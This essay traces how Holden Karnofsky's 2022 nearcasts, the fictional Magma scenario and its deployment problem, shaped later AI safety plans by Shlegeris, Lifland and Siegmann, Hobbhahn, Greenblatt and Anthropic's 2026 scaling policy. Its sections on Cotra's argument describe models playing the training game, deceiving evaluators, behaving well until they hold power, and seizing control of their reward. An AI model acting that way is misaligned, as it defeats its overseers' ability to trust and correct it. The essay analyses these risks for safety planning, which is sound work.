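# How the 2022 AI nearcasts shaped short-timeline AI safety plans of 2024 to 2026

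## What the 2022 nearcasts assumed and advised

A nearcast answers strategic questions about transformative AI by assuming that such AI arrives in a world otherwise similar to today's. Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to make the future qualitatively different, for instance by automating most scientific research. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, introduced the word "nearcast" in 2022 in a series of essays about a fictional AI company close to building transformative AI. He took the company and much of its situation from Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, published that July, and asked what the company should do. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers who expected transformative AI within a few years wrote safety plans, checklists, scenarios and wargames about much the same situation.

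Karnofsky, a grantmaker, thought advanced AI might make this the most important century in human history, but he could name few actions that he was sure would help, because most candidates help under one theory of AI's future and do harm under another. *How to make the best of the most important century?*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, sorts these theories into two frames. In the caution frame, the worst outcomes come from building powerful AI too fast, and the remedy is coordination, possibly worldwide, to ease the pressure to race. In the competition frame, the main concern is who builds it first. He later warned on the blog that people who hear how powerful AI could become may adopt the competition frame simply because it is easier to understand.

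A funder who backs a careful company, or a country with good institutions, may intensify the AI race and leave everybody less time for safety work. A funder who pays for campaigns in favour of caution can cause careful developers to fall behind, because they are the most likely to listen. The right balance depends on how hard it is to align AI systems, that is, to get them to pursue what their developers intend. Nobody had good evidence on this, but Karnofsky (2022), in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, argued that such evidence would free up a great deal of money, either for spreading the case for coordination if alignment is very hard or for speeding up the wisest developers if it isn't.

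An appendix to the same post, from February 2022, contains an early version of the nearcast. Karnofsky suggested that a researcher could estimate how hard alignment is by taking an "anytime alignment" perspective: suppose it suddenly became clear that someone could build transformative AI within a few months using current techniques, and write down the concrete practices that would reduce the danger. In his sketch, the developer would train a system for some helpful job, such as a specific kind of safety research or advising people on strategy. Before the full training, it would try sandbox experiments from existing alignment research until the system behaved in some specified way. It would then train the system more broadly while limiting its activities. The researcher would estimate the probability that the whole plan would end in catastrophe, show the plan to others and find out why they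 disagreed. The plan was then a way to estimate the difficulty of alignment, so even a poor plan with an honest probability would have been useful, whereas the nearcasts were mainly meant to work out the plan itself.

The appendix also asks when and how to build and deploy powerful AI while unsure how safe it is and how close others are to deploying their own, which Karnofsky and his colleague Luke Muehlhauser called the AI deployment problem. In his example, the head of an AI lab is at least 95% confident that three months of affordable scaling would turn one of its systems into a "virtual scientist" able to automate research. Aligning that system with confidence would take at least another year, and the lab has little idea whether its rivals have reached the same point. It could build the system and hope for the best. It could also approach the other labs or its government, but it would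 have to decide what to show the labs or what to ask the government for. Karnofsky knew of no plausible proposal for what a lab in that position should generally do, and he knew of at most a handful of people who aimed to produce one within a year. He had worked through many such cases himself and summarized them in a flowchart. Preventing the theft of a trained model seemed to him extremely difficult and extremely important in a broad range of these cases.

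### Nearcasting and the Magma scenario

Later in 2022, Karnofsky named this approach "nearcasting", after the "nowcasting" used in election coverage. In 2016, FiveThirtyEight published a now-cast alongside its forecasts. 270toWin's *Electoral maps derived from FiveThirtyEight forecasts* showed two forecasts of the vote on 8 November beside a now-cast of who would win if the election were held immediately. A now-cast is easier to make because it doesn't require guessing how opinion will change. Karnofsky thought that imagining transformative AI arriving on the day of writing went a bit far, so he assumed instead that the world would have changed little by the time it arrived. He worked with a version of this assumption in which it arrives soon, through methods like those AI companies already use. Conclusions about this scenario then serve as a starting point for asking how the real future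 might differ. He also thought the near cases were worth studying for their own sake, since they leave the least time to react.

His scenario has these terms:

- The protagonist is a single AI company, Magma, which keeps the name Cotra gave it.
- Magma's leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI soon, say within a year, and they haven't already built it without noticing.
- The route is human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT), Cotra's name for training one model on many kinds of task by rewarding behaviour that human judges approve. Roughly, people give the model a thumbs up or a thumbs down, over and over, across a very broad range of work.
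- Magma can afford some deliberate delay for safety's sake, between six months and two years, before it has to worry that a less careful rival will deploy something similar.
- Little else has changed. Researchers may have improved on the Transformer, the network design behind the language models of 2022, but models still learn by trial and error and nobody can say much about what goes on inside them. AI has many new commercial uses, perhaps with a substantial economic effect. It has not fully automated science, the world economy is not growing by more than 30% a year (about ten times the usual rate), and AI gives nobody a decisive strategic advantage.

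Karnofsky's scenario places transformative AI a year away in a world that has hardly changed, which implies a fast takeoff, a very rapid passage from ordinary life to something radically unfamiliar. He pointed this out himself and called it a key way in which reality would probably differ from his scenario. He did expect a much faster transition than the vast majority of people imagine, but not quite this fast. He kept the assumption because it is easier to think through one large decision, whether to deploy a very powerful system, than the twentieth decision that year to release something slightly more capable and slightly more dangerous than what is already available. This simplification leaves out the long run of small releases in which a real company would form its habits.

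### Why takeover is the default in Cotra's article

Karnofsky took his reasons for thinking Magma was in danger from Cotra, who argued that a takeover by misaligned AI is more likely than not if three assumptions hold. The first is that companies race to train the most powerful models they can, without pausing before those models could defeat all of humanity. The second is that HFDT scales far enough to produce AI that advances science by itself, using larger models and harder tasks but the same basic training strategy. The third is that companies make only a naive safety effort, working hard on day-to-day good behaviour but taking only the most obvious steps against takeover. Cotra thought the second assumption plausible and did not try to defend it. She adopted the other two without believing them, to see what happens when nobody takes special care.

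In her story, Magma trains a single model, Alex, to do whatever a human scientist can do at a computer. Alex first learns to predict text, video and other data, and then to imitate what a person would do next. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to collect as much reward as possible over an episode, which is a bounded stretch of work. The tasks include mathematics puzzles, games, software, factual questions and business advice, and the rewards come from both human judges and automatic scores. She picked these techniques because AI developers already used all of them in 2022. A team with a suitable untrained network, enough computing power and money to pay people to set and mark tasks could potentially have started right away.

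A model that can do frontier research will also know that it is in training and know a lot about its evaluators, which Cotra calls situational awareness. The evaluators reward falsehoods they believe, respond to charm, and underrate harms that are slow, diffuse or rare. Cotra gives the example of a model that the Catholic Church trains in the 1400s and that discovers heliocentrism. It would earn more reward by lying about the discovery, or at least fudging it, than by reporting it honestly. Training therefore pushes Alex towards what she calls playing the training game, which means making its behaviour look as desirable as possible to the evaluators and knowingly disregarding their intent whenever that earns more reward.

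Obvious safety measures don't remove the incentive to deceive. A model that plays the training game behaves honestly when honesty earns the most reward and deceives when deceit earns more. Over all of training, an honest model can at best match its reward, and only if the designers have left no situation in which Alex could spot a lie that would increase its reward. Hiring more thoughtful judges, testing the model with tempting situations and penalising bad conduct after the fact all change which lies are rewarded, but Cotra doubted that a naive version of these measures would eliminate every such lie.

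The damage is limited while Alex stays in the laboratory. Then Magma deploys perhaps millions of copies to do research, and the copies improve the chips they run on, earn money to buy more of them, and refine their own design. Magma's staff lose track of the details and rely on crude signals such as whether profits are rising. At some point, Alex can get more reward by seizing control of whatever process issues it than by continuing to earn it. If training has left Alex with some other goal, human control probably stands in the way of that too. She argued that if Magma caught and punished an early, clumsy attempt to seize control, the punishment would probably select for patience.

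This chain of reasoning is not based on experiments, and Cotra wrote that she was not confident of even the conditional claim. The most disputable step is from incentive to outcome. Some people had suggested to her that honest or obedient behaviour might be especially natural or simple for a network to learn, so that training would settle on it even if it earned slightly less reward. She found the arguments unconvincing and thought it brittle to bet that deep learning would be strong enough to produce a transformative model yet fall short in exactly the convenient way. That is a good reason for a company not to count on such a bias, but it does not settle whether the bias exists. She expected ordinary evidence to settle that slowly, if at all, because a model that had learned to behave well and one that had learned to pass safety tests would pass the same tests.

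The scenario was not her main forecast either, so both authors were reasoning about a faster transition than they expected. She expected slower progress, more division of labour among specialised models, and systems that developers train continuously over many years, with no real line between laboratory and deployment. She put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at "more than" 5%.

Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* presented Ajeya Cotra's conclusion to lay readers. It said that without specific countermeasures, disaster is likely by default if the AI development methods of the day lead directly to powerful enough AI. For his nearcast, Karnofsky kept Cotra's training method but assumed that the hypothetical AI company, Magma, takes the possibility of takeover seriously and has some time to act on it.

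### Action risk, inaction risk and the three phases

A company in Magma's position faces two risks. Action risk is the danger that its AI causes a catastrophe because the company has unwittingly trained a very powerful system to pursue goals that nobody intended. Inaction risk is the danger that the company holds back and somebody else, quite possibly less careful, deploys a similar system. The deployment problem is how to balance these risks.

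Karnofsky added another fictional actor here, IAIA, which tracks AI projects and acts against dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty-backed agency. He assumed that Magma and IAIA both do what is best for humanity and that each believes this of the other. He admitted the setup was rosy and chose it to bring out as many strategies as possible. Some of them would need rethinking if Magma and IAIA distrusted each other.

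In phase 1, no system is yet both transformative and reliably aligned. Magma may be close to building a transformative one, or may have one that it doesn't dare deploy. Its central job is alignment, for which Karnofsky had drawn up a separate list of measures. It also has to protect its computers from thieves who want the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) and from its own unfinished models, which might exploit security holes. It should seek deals with other developers, from limited information sharing to mergers. A rival that holds shares in Magma has less reason to race it. Magma should also produce what he called public goods, such as demonstrations of AI systems manipulating their supervisors, so that others can judge how great the danger is.

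Throughout the plan, Karnofsky wanted Magma and IAIA to share some of what they knew about avoiding misaligned AI with cautious developers only, because such knowledge often overlaps with knowledge of how to build powerful AI. He left open how anyone would decide which developers count as cautious, which is a significant gap because the plan relies on that distinction so often.

Phase 2 begins once Magma has a system that is transformative and reliably aligned, while others could still deploy dangerous ones. Magma can now reduce inaction risk by using its systems as well as by moving quickly. The systems can patch security holes that a misaligned AI would exploit, watch for signs of such an AI at work, and compete for the money it might otherwise earn. They can also help align stronger successors and advise on strategy. Magma keeps improving its systems' capabilities because the plan works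 only if careful developers stay ahead. Karnofsky hoped for a self-reinforcing lead, in which safe systems reach the market first, attract wide use and resources because people see them as safe, and help with the research that keeps them ahead.

He saw three ways this might fail. Alignment methods that worked on early systems might stop working on stronger ones. Attack might be so much easier than defence that dangerous systems would do catastrophic damage even when safe ones had several times their resources. Careless developers might also spend more than careful ones. In these cases, or in phase 1 if the threat came early, he thought IAIA might call on governments to suppress dangerous AI development by any means necessary, including cyberattack and a credible threat of military force. He also allowed that Magma and IAIA might have to support deploying a system with a real chance of catastrophic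 misalignment, reasoning that someone else's would be worse. He called this a true last resort and wanted a high bar for it, since any actor is liable to think the world would be better off if it went first. He didn't say how high the bar should be or who should check the company's judgement.

By phase 3, misaligned AI is no longer a significant threat anywhere. The remaining danger comes from people, including governments that use obedient AI to seize power and perhaps make a bad order permanent. Karnofsky suggested that if several actors are making credible bids for lasting global dominance, a company might back a beneficial coalition, and IAIA might try to broker an enforceable compromise. If existing governments are still in place and mostly respect one another's borders, the work is to help people become more capable and more inclined to care about everyone's good. He sketched this phase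 very loosely. By default he left governments as they are and treated improving them as a task for the whole world, partly to offer an end state that many parties could accept.

The boundaries between the phases are not sharp. Karnofsky said readers could think of them as before and after someone solves the alignment problem, but he disliked that description. He expected a series of alignment problems as systems grew more capable, with a developer at each step taking as many measures as it could for the specific system and use.

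### Advice for 2022, and its standing

This implied steps that real companies should take immediately. They should develop extremely strong information security, set up legal arrangements for sharing secrets with trusted competitors, and adopt internal rules against spreading exciting new capabilities that could draw careless developers into the field. They should find out which competitors and officials would listen fairly if they came to believe that transformative AI was imminent. They should perhaps use their models to find security holes, catch misbehaviour in other models and help with alignment research. Karnofsky also wanted people to start work on frameworks for monitoring AI projects and judging how dangerous a system is. He did not think it was a good idea to push for an actual regulatory body yet, and he doubted that heavy regulation would be productive then.

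Much of this concerns companies' willingness to act more than the invention of new methods. Karnofsky thought that much could depend on how much effort leading companies put into known alignment methods while under commercial pressure and without definitive evidence that the danger was real. He rejected both the view that alignment is a purely technical problem for independent researchers to solve and the view that companies should deploy AI applications as fast and as widely as possible.

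He had a major reservation about the method. People are arguably quite bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and most of the impressive knowledge humans have gained rests on observation and experiment. He expected nearcasting to be vastly less trustworthy than good natural science, and any nearcast to look silly in at least some respects afterwards. He still gave three reasons not to dismiss nearcasts, though they don't justify relying on them. He thought the case that people reason badly about the long run was weaker than its reputation, that past futurists had not used practices such as putting probabilities on their predictions, and that the track record of a whole style of thinking is rarely strong evidence.

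Karnofsky drew a useful comparison with the weather. One can reasonably predict that average global temperature will rise over several decades, but it is very hard to say whether it will rain on a particular day a few weeks away. A scenario contains both kinds of claim, and part of the skill is to avoid betting heavily on the second kind. Magma's year of warning, its months to spare and its training recipe could each be either kind, and Karnofsky did not claim to have a well-grounded way to tell them apart.

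## How later planners can be shown to have drawn on the nearcasts

Anybody who expects transformative AI within a few years will probably picture a company building it in a familiar world, so a later plan can resemble Karnofsky's nearcasts without drawing on them. The strongest evidence of influence is a citation in which planners name the nearcasts and explain what they took from them or found lacking. Shared authorship is weaker evidence, because somebody who worked on the nearcasts and later helped to write a plan may not have used them for it. Resemblance between the texts is the weakest evidence.

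### Planners who cited Karnofsky

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, asked in January 2025 what a safety plan should contain if AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027. He cited lists of measures from Karnofsky's 2022 nearcast and from Sam Bowman of the AI company Anthropic, but called them insufficient for the stakes. He added that he didn't think either author had meant his list as an extensive plan. The citation shows that Hobbhahn knew Karnofsky's list, but not that any measure in his own plan came from it.

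Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, drew much more on Karnofsky. In a 2023 talk on how to align transformative AI, given at an Effective Altruism Global conference in San Francisco, he said he was "cribbing heavily" from Karnofsky's analysis of the deployment problem, though he added that they disagreed on some points.

Shlegeris's scenario is recognisably Karnofsky's. Magma has to weigh inaction risk against action risk, which Shlegeris called "accident risk". He limited his own job to a period of one or two years that starts when AI is not very important and ends when the economy is doubling every month or so. He said that earlier problems were somebody else's and that later ones would move too fast for him to help.

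Magma's systems would do much the same work as in Karnofsky's second phase, including earning the easy money before a misaligned AI could. Shlegeris gave an example he admitted was a bit lame, that a misaligned AI would struggle to raise funds through online poker if aligned AIs already dominated the game.

Shlegeris expected a company to train such a system much as Cotra had described, and he saw two ways for this to end in disaster. The people judging the model's work might approve harmful actions because the model knows something about the consequences that they don't. Or the model might behave well throughout training and do something catastrophic once it has real power. Karnofsky had named the second danger the King Lear problem, after the king who gives his realm to the daughters who flatter him. Shlegeris said he hadn't known the play's plot until he read Karnofsky's post, which is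 direct evidence that he drew on it.

He proposed addressing poor judging by having AI systems help the judges. For the King Lear problem, he proposed staging situations in which the model believes it has a good opportunity to do something catastrophic. Lear could likewise have announced that he had handed over the kingdom, then watched his daughters for a week before doing so. In the second half of the talk, Shlegeris used the nearcast to decide which technical research directions he favoured.

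When he published the talk, he regretted its tone. He thought there was a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover if companies followed this kind of plan and deployed transformative AI within ten years, and he called it unacceptable for them to impose that risk on the world. The plan made sense only for developers already in dire circumstances. He hoped people could coordinate to reduce the risk to about 1%, for example by spreading the automation of research over a decade instead of a year.

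### Lifland and Siegmann's revision of Magma's plan

Eli Lifland and Charlotte Siegmann did the most detailed work on the nearcasts apart from Karnofsky's own. In 2022 they published a long response to his essay on how Magma might align its AI, after he gave them feedback on a draft. Karnofsky had suggested much the same exercise that February. They rewrote parts of the plan, listed their disagreements and estimated its chance of success. They expected many of the strategies to fail, and wrote that they would regret it if readers took the document for a promising plan.

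In their alternative to Karnofsky's plan, Magma also helps other cautious developers with alignment, and the leading companies agree in advance to deploy whichever AI turns out to be most aligned, no matter who built it. Magma might then have to leave a fairly well-aligned system unused. It could also show its test results to policymakers to argue for strict regulation.

This change arises because alignment depends partly on luck. Suppose one company has a 10% chance of building a fully aligned AI and another has a 4% chance. The first company will probably fail, and a good test will probably reveal the failure. The first company should then prefer to let its rival try, even though the rival put less into safety.

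A small model in their appendix quantifies the idea. Two firms spend 1 and 0.75 units of resources on alignment. Each firm's result can fall up to 0.5 above or below what it spent, with every value in that range equally likely, and the value of the future is the square of the result. The smaller spender's AI therefore has an expected value of about 0.65. If the bigger spender runs a test that halves its uncertainty, they calculated a 30% chance that it will prefer its rival's AI.

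Their calculation lets the test point to results that the firm had already ruled out, so the 30% is doubtful, but the conclusion holds in a stricter version. In that version, the test reveals only whether the firm's result lies in the upper or lower half of its range. The lower half has an expected value of 0.58, so the firm should prefer its rival's AI half the time.

Lifland and Siegmann also disagreed with Karnofsky about deception. He had argued that even a small increase in the odds of catching deceptive behaviour could greatly reduce what an AI gains from it, particularly if the developer punishes the hardest-to-detect kinds most severely. They replied that the developer must also know how often it catches each kind and must rarely punish honest behaviour by mistake. In their example, supervisors believe they catch half of some class of bad actions and double the penalty to compensate,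 but they actually catch 5%.

In an invented example, an honest action earns 1 point, a successful deception earns 2, and a detected deception loses 2. If supervisors catch half of the deceptions, deception earns nothing on average, so honesty is the better choice. If they catch only 5%, deception earns 1.8 points on average. Raising the penalty above 18 points would make honesty the better choice again, but only if supervisors never punish honest actions. If they also wrongly punish 5% of honest actions, no penalty is large enough, because it falls on honest and deceptive actions equally often.

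The argument also assumes that the AI cares about reward in the first place, which Lifland and Siegmann didn't take for granted.

They were more pessimistic than Karnofsky about debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides which is right. The theoretical case for debate depended on judges who reason perfectly, and they did not find the experimental results encouraging. Researchers in one line of work found that a dishonest debater can often make an argument whose fatal error is very hard to find.

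Karnofsky thought it promising to reward an AI for plans that a person approves instead of for their results in the world. Only Lifland had doubts about this. He was not convinced that tricking a person into approving a bad plan is much harder than manipulating events in the world. He also expected that breaking work into steps a person can check would make advanced systems much less capable, just as, he wrote, a million chess players rated 1500 couldn't combine to beat one rated 2800.

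They also asked whether companies were likely to have the six months to two years that Karnofsky allowed for deliberate delay. Companies may have longer if they can cooperate, but less than six months if they compete and spy on one another.

Lifland gave Magma a 25% chance of avoiding an AI-caused existential catastrophe, with a range of 10–50%, and Siegmann gave it 56%, with a range of 42–78%. The ranges show where each thought the estimate might end up after a few months of full-time thinking. Lifland guessed that Karnofsky's estimate was roughly 50%, though Karnofsky hadn't given a figure.

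Part of the gap arises because they required different things of Magma. Lifland was more than 95% confident that Magma would eventually need an AI with values good enough to be trusted with the whole future. He gave a 10% chance that unforeseen theoretical insights would produce such an AI and 5% to each of three other routes, including a makeshift method that turns out to work. Siegmann assumed for simplicity that an AI that does what people intend would be enough. She put the chance of getting one without months of alignment work at 10–60%. If that failed, she gave Magma a 50–90% chance of success with useful AI assistants and 10% without them. She thought Magma was equally likely to have them or not.

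Neither Lifland nor Siegmann expected extra effort to change the odds much. They asked what would happen if half of the people working on AI risk, weighted by talent, disappeared. Lifland estimated that the chance of avoiding catastrophe would fall by about 3% of its value, and Siegmann estimated 0.4%. Lifland thought success depended mostly on how hard alignment is, which nobody controls. Karnofsky, by contrast, had written that taking the risk more seriously was likely to reduce it.

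Lifland later co-wrote AI 2027, a 2025 scenario about a race to superhuman AI. He had thought hard about Magma by then, so he could have brought ideas from it. But his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo had published a scenario in 2021, a year before Karnofsky introduced the word "nearcast". Lifland's authorship therefore can't show whether Magma or Kokotajlo's earlier scenario shaped AI 2027, or how much.

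### Karnofsky at Anthropic

Karnofsky joined Anthropic around the beginning of 2025 and described the job that July in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He advised the company on preparing for the risks of advanced AI, and much of his work concerned its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. He also led its threat modelling, working out in detail what might go wrong and what protection that requires. He is married to Anthropic's president and co-founder, and said he was not exactly a neutral party.

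He kept several of his 2022 concerns. He still wanted strong security, but he now suspected that preventing sabotage and secret loyalties in AI systems mattered more than preventing the theft of their weights. He hoped to persuade Anthropic to adopt a plan to stop people from using AI to seize power, the main danger in his third phase. He also thought a leading company could help by publishing evidence about how its models behave, much as he had wanted Magma to do.

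In 2025 he also rejected the idea that the AI race is mainly a coordination problem in which everyone would like to slow down. He said that too many developers wanted to race, and that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries left the field. In 2022 he had worried that people would be too quick to see AI development as a competition. Any influence he had at Anthropic therefore came from his views in 2025 and 2026, which differed in some ways from those in the nearcasts.

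Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dates the original policy to September 2023 and version 2.0 to October 2024, both before he joined the company. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and that Karnofsky had advocated the changes.

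The reasoning for version 3.0 is close to the nearcast's idea of inaction risk. According to GovAI, Anthropic argues that if it slowed down to put protections in place while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead. Karnofsky, who led the policy, had made a similar point after his 2022 nearcasts and before his work at Anthropic. In his 2024 report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, he suggested that companies could include escape clauses in their safety commitments, releasing them if a developer without such commitments came close to building more capable models.

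That is good evidence that Karnofsky's views stayed consistent, but Anthropic didn't need him to supply the argument. Months before he joined, Bowman had written that staying close to the frontier was perhaps the company's top priority while it prepared for transformative AI, subject to potentially very demanding safety constraints.

### Bowman's Checklist

Bowman leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, and his essay *The Checklist* (2024) sets out what he thought Anthropic or a similar developer would have to achieve. He assumed that transformative AI would probably arrive within the decade, in a business, policy and cultural context "not wildly different from today". He divided the work into three periods. All this looks much like Karnofsky's scenario.

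The likeness is weaker on closer reading, because Bowman's periods follow the capabilities of the strongest models, whereas Karnofsky's depend on progress against misaligned AI. Bowman doesn't mention Karnofsky or Magma or use the word "nearcast", but he writes that most of his ideas ultimately come from outside Anthropic and that he can't credit or even keep track of everyone who influenced him. He also quotes an unnamed person on getting "a lot of useful work out of AIs". A link in the essay could still point to one of the nearcasts, so the essay's place in the table is based only on its wording.

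Bowman published the essay in September 2024, so Karnofsky can't have shaped it as a colleague. Bowman may have read the nearcasts or heard about them from others, but nothing in the essay shows that he did.

| Text | Grade | Evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and Siegmann's response (2022) | Citation | They rewrote Magma's plan, with feedback from Karnofsky | How many later planners used it |
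| Shlegeris's talk (2023) | Citation | He credited the deployment-problem analysis and used its terms | How much of his later work came from it |
| Hobbhahn's post (2025) | Citation | He cited Karnofsky's list and found it insufficient | Which measures he took from it, if any |
| AI 2027 (2025) | Authorship | Lifland had worked on the Magma scenario | Whether he drew on that work |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 (2026) | Authorship | Karnofsky led its development | Whether the 2022 essays mattered apart from his later views |
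| *The Checklist* (2024) | Resemblance | Bowman assumed a similar world and a similar developer | Whether Karnofsky was among his uncredited sources |

### Shared sources and colleagues

The planners might also resemble one another because they read the same older work and talked to the same people. Karnofsky took Magma and its training method from Cotra. Shlegeris thanked Cotra and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt for conversations that helped with his talk, and Hobbhahn thanked Greenblatt and Shlegeris for comments on his post. Many of the methods Lifland and Siegmann discussed, including debate, predate the nearcasts.

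Later planners may have reached some of these ideas on their own. Shlegeris said that using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems would have been obvious to nearly everyone, even if no alignment researcher had pointed it out. OpenAI also published an approach in 2022 that relied on AI systems to help with alignment research. Finding this idea in a plan from 2024 or 2025 is therefore very weak evidence that the planner got it from Karnofsky. The same is true of the assumption that the world will have changed little by the time transformative AI arrives, which follows almost automatically from expecting it soon.

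Unusual features are better evidence that a later planner drew on the nearcasts. The name Magma could equally have come from Cotra or Karnofsky, but inaction risk and the King Lear problem point to Karnofsky. Shlegeris used both, so shared sources are a poor explanation for his talk, even without the acknowledgement. They can easily explain Bowman's essay, which used neither.

Ideas can also spread through shared colleagues without being cited. After his talk, Shlegeris was working with Greenblatt on a more detailed proposal for aligning very powerful models if developers had to do it immediately. Greenblatt wrote a plan for technical AI safety with current science that same year, and both later commented on Hobbhahn's draft. Some of Karnofsky's thinking could have reached Hobbhahn through them, as well as through the list he cited. No one has documented that it did, and if Hobbhahn picked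 up an idea in conversation, he may not have known where it came from.

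## The hypothetical developer and the delay it can afford

Karnofsky addressed his nearcast to Magma, a hypothetical developer, rather than to AI companies in general. That choice settled who makes the decisions, what they want, and how much time they can give up to get it. Few people would object to the general advice that developers should slow down when a system looks dangerous, but they are more likely to disagree about which developer should slow down and for how many months. With one company and a known amount of time, a planner can ask whether a particular safety measure is worth the delay.

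He wrote that he focused on a single company purely for convenience and would have said largely the same things about more companies. Magma is therefore not a prediction that one company will be far ahead. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues later used an invented company, OpenBrain, in much the same way in AI 2027.

In *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022), Karnofsky specified that Magma does what it can for humanity "in actuality, not just in intention". This is a strong assumption because it covers competence as well as motives. A company whose leaders want safety but misread their own test results would not meet it.

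Magma's deliberate delay of 6 to 24 months applies to any one system, and Karnofsky added in a footnote that the whole scenario need not fit into that period. Magma keeps trying to stay ahead, so it may gain more time. But if it uses all of a six-month lead on its first system and gains nothing from that system's help with research, it will have no time to spare for the second.

### Where the delay comes from

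Karnofsky wrote that such a delay might be possible for one or both of two reasons. Magma might be well ahead because it has more money, better algorithms or more talented staff, or its closest competitors might be about as cautious as it is.

A company's lead shrinks as it delays. Rivals' caution doesn't run out in the same way, but it is harder to observe, and it stops helping as soon as one rival changes its mind or a careless newcomer catches up. Suppose Magma is two months ahead of a careful rival and nine months ahead of a careless one. It can delay for nine months if the careful rival also waits, but only two months otherwise. Magma's delay is limited by its lead over the nearest company that would not wait, so persuading one competitor to wait could help Magma more than months of faster research.

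That is a good argument for the deals Karnofsky wanted Magma to seek with other companies. One commenter on his post thought such deals might be easier than people assume, at least among companies that care about safety. The commenter doubted that either DeepMind or OpenAI knew what it would do with great power in the long run, let alone believed it would do something better than the other. If so, part of the pressure to race is psychological, and fairly small incentives might overcome it, though nobody has shown that they would.

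### Delays in the later plans

In his January 2025 post, Hobbhahn imagined a company that fully expects to build artificial general intelligence by 2027. It promises to carry out any plan he gives it that delays it by no more than three months, whereas Karnofsky had assumed a possible delay of six months to two years. Hobbhahn also assumed that nobody would be willing to stop racing and that researchers would make no major breakthroughs in most alignment techniques. He chose these assumptions to be conservative, so the three-month limit is not a forecast.

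The two figures also measure different things. Karnofsky's is how long Magma can wait before a less careful rival catches up, while Hobbhahn's is how long a company is willing to wait. A company with a year's lead might still refuse to delay by more than three months.

Greenblatt varied both in an October 2025 post on plans A, B, C and D for misalignment risk, which he ordered from the most political will to the least:

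- In Plan A, governments reach a strong international agreement that mostly ends the race and lets developers slow down for a long time, such as ten years.
- In Plan B, the US government makes it one of its top few national security priorities to buy lead time for American AI companies, though not necessarily because it fears misalignment. Developers can spend one to three years on reducing the risk.
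- In Plan C, governments do too little to change the picture, but the leading company will spend much of its lead on safety. That lead is two to nine months, measured against companies that would not spend as much.
- In Plan D, the leading company doesn't take misalignment very seriously in practice. Between 10 and 30 of its staff do, and they can get about 3% of its computing power for work on the problem.

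His Plan A is separate from the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which is a verified deal between the United States and China. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes that deal.

Greenblatt measures the lead in Plan C in a way that combines Karnofsky's two reasons for delay, since a rival equally willing to wait doesn't reduce the lead. Karnofsky's range looks generous next to Greenblatt's figures, which give a company acting alone at most nine months in Plan C and include longer delays only when a government helps. If Greenblatt is right, Magma could get six months by its own efforts but would probably need outside help to get 24. This comparison is an inference, and Karnofsky also allowed for a long delay if all the close competitors are cautious.

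| Plan | Addressee | Assumed motives | Assumed delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's nearcast (2022) | Magma | Does what is best for humanity | 6–24 months for a given system |
| Hobbhahn's post (2025) | A company expecting to succeed by 2027 | Will follow a safety plan but won't stop racing | At most 3 months |
| Greenblatt's Plan A (2025) | Governments and developers under an agreement | Strong will to slow down | Long, for example 10 years |
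| Greenblatt's Plan B | The US government and American companies | The government puts a high priority on lead time | 1–3 years |
| Greenblatt's Plan C | The leading company | Will spend much of its lead on safety | Much of a 2–9 month lead |
| Greenblatt's Plan D | 10–30 concerned employees | The company's leaders give safety little priority | Far less than the company's full lead |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 (2026) | Anthropic | Wants to lower overall risk and keep its place among leading developers | As long as needed while it has a significant lead |

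The entries on addressees and motives partly rest on interpretation, because planners rarely state them so briefly.

### Anthropic's conditions for a delay

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a real company's delays depend on the position of its competitors. The previous policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risks from its own models to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic dropped this commitment because less careful rivals might overtake it if it paused alone. It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

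Anthropic's new commitments are in an appendix. One applies if Anthropic has developed a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and if it can't yet make that argument, it will hold the model back "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It doesn't say how many months make a lead significant.

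Another commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors that have such models, or soon will, can make strong arguments that their risks are contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall efforts to reduce risk, and will delay until it can. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safety measure that is clearly better than its own and costs no more to adopt, but it won't necessarily delay to do so.

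The first two conditions closely resemble Karnofsky's reasons why Magma could wait. He led the work on version 3.0, so the resemblance suggests a link, but that link is still an inference from the wording.

Neither commitment covers a close race between companies that don't yet know how to make their models safe. Suppose Anthropic is tied with one rival, and neither can make a strong argument that its model is safe. The first commitment doesn't apply because Anthropic has no lead, and the second doesn't apply because the rival can't make the required argument. Even if the rival had the same policy, neither company would have promised to wait, although both might prefer to. One careless competitor with a highly capable model would also release Anthropic from the second commitment.

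Anthropic writes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies and will have to use its best judgement. Since the commitments require clear or strong evidence about competitors, a company that is unsure is also free to go ahead.

Anthropic is also free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. It described one of the changes in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, released in April 2026, as a clarification of this point, and said the same had already been true of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). In version 3.4, from July 2026, the company keeps the condition about a significant lead and says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the commitments don't cover. This makes its intentions clearer, but outsiders can't hold it to a pause that it has only promised to consider.

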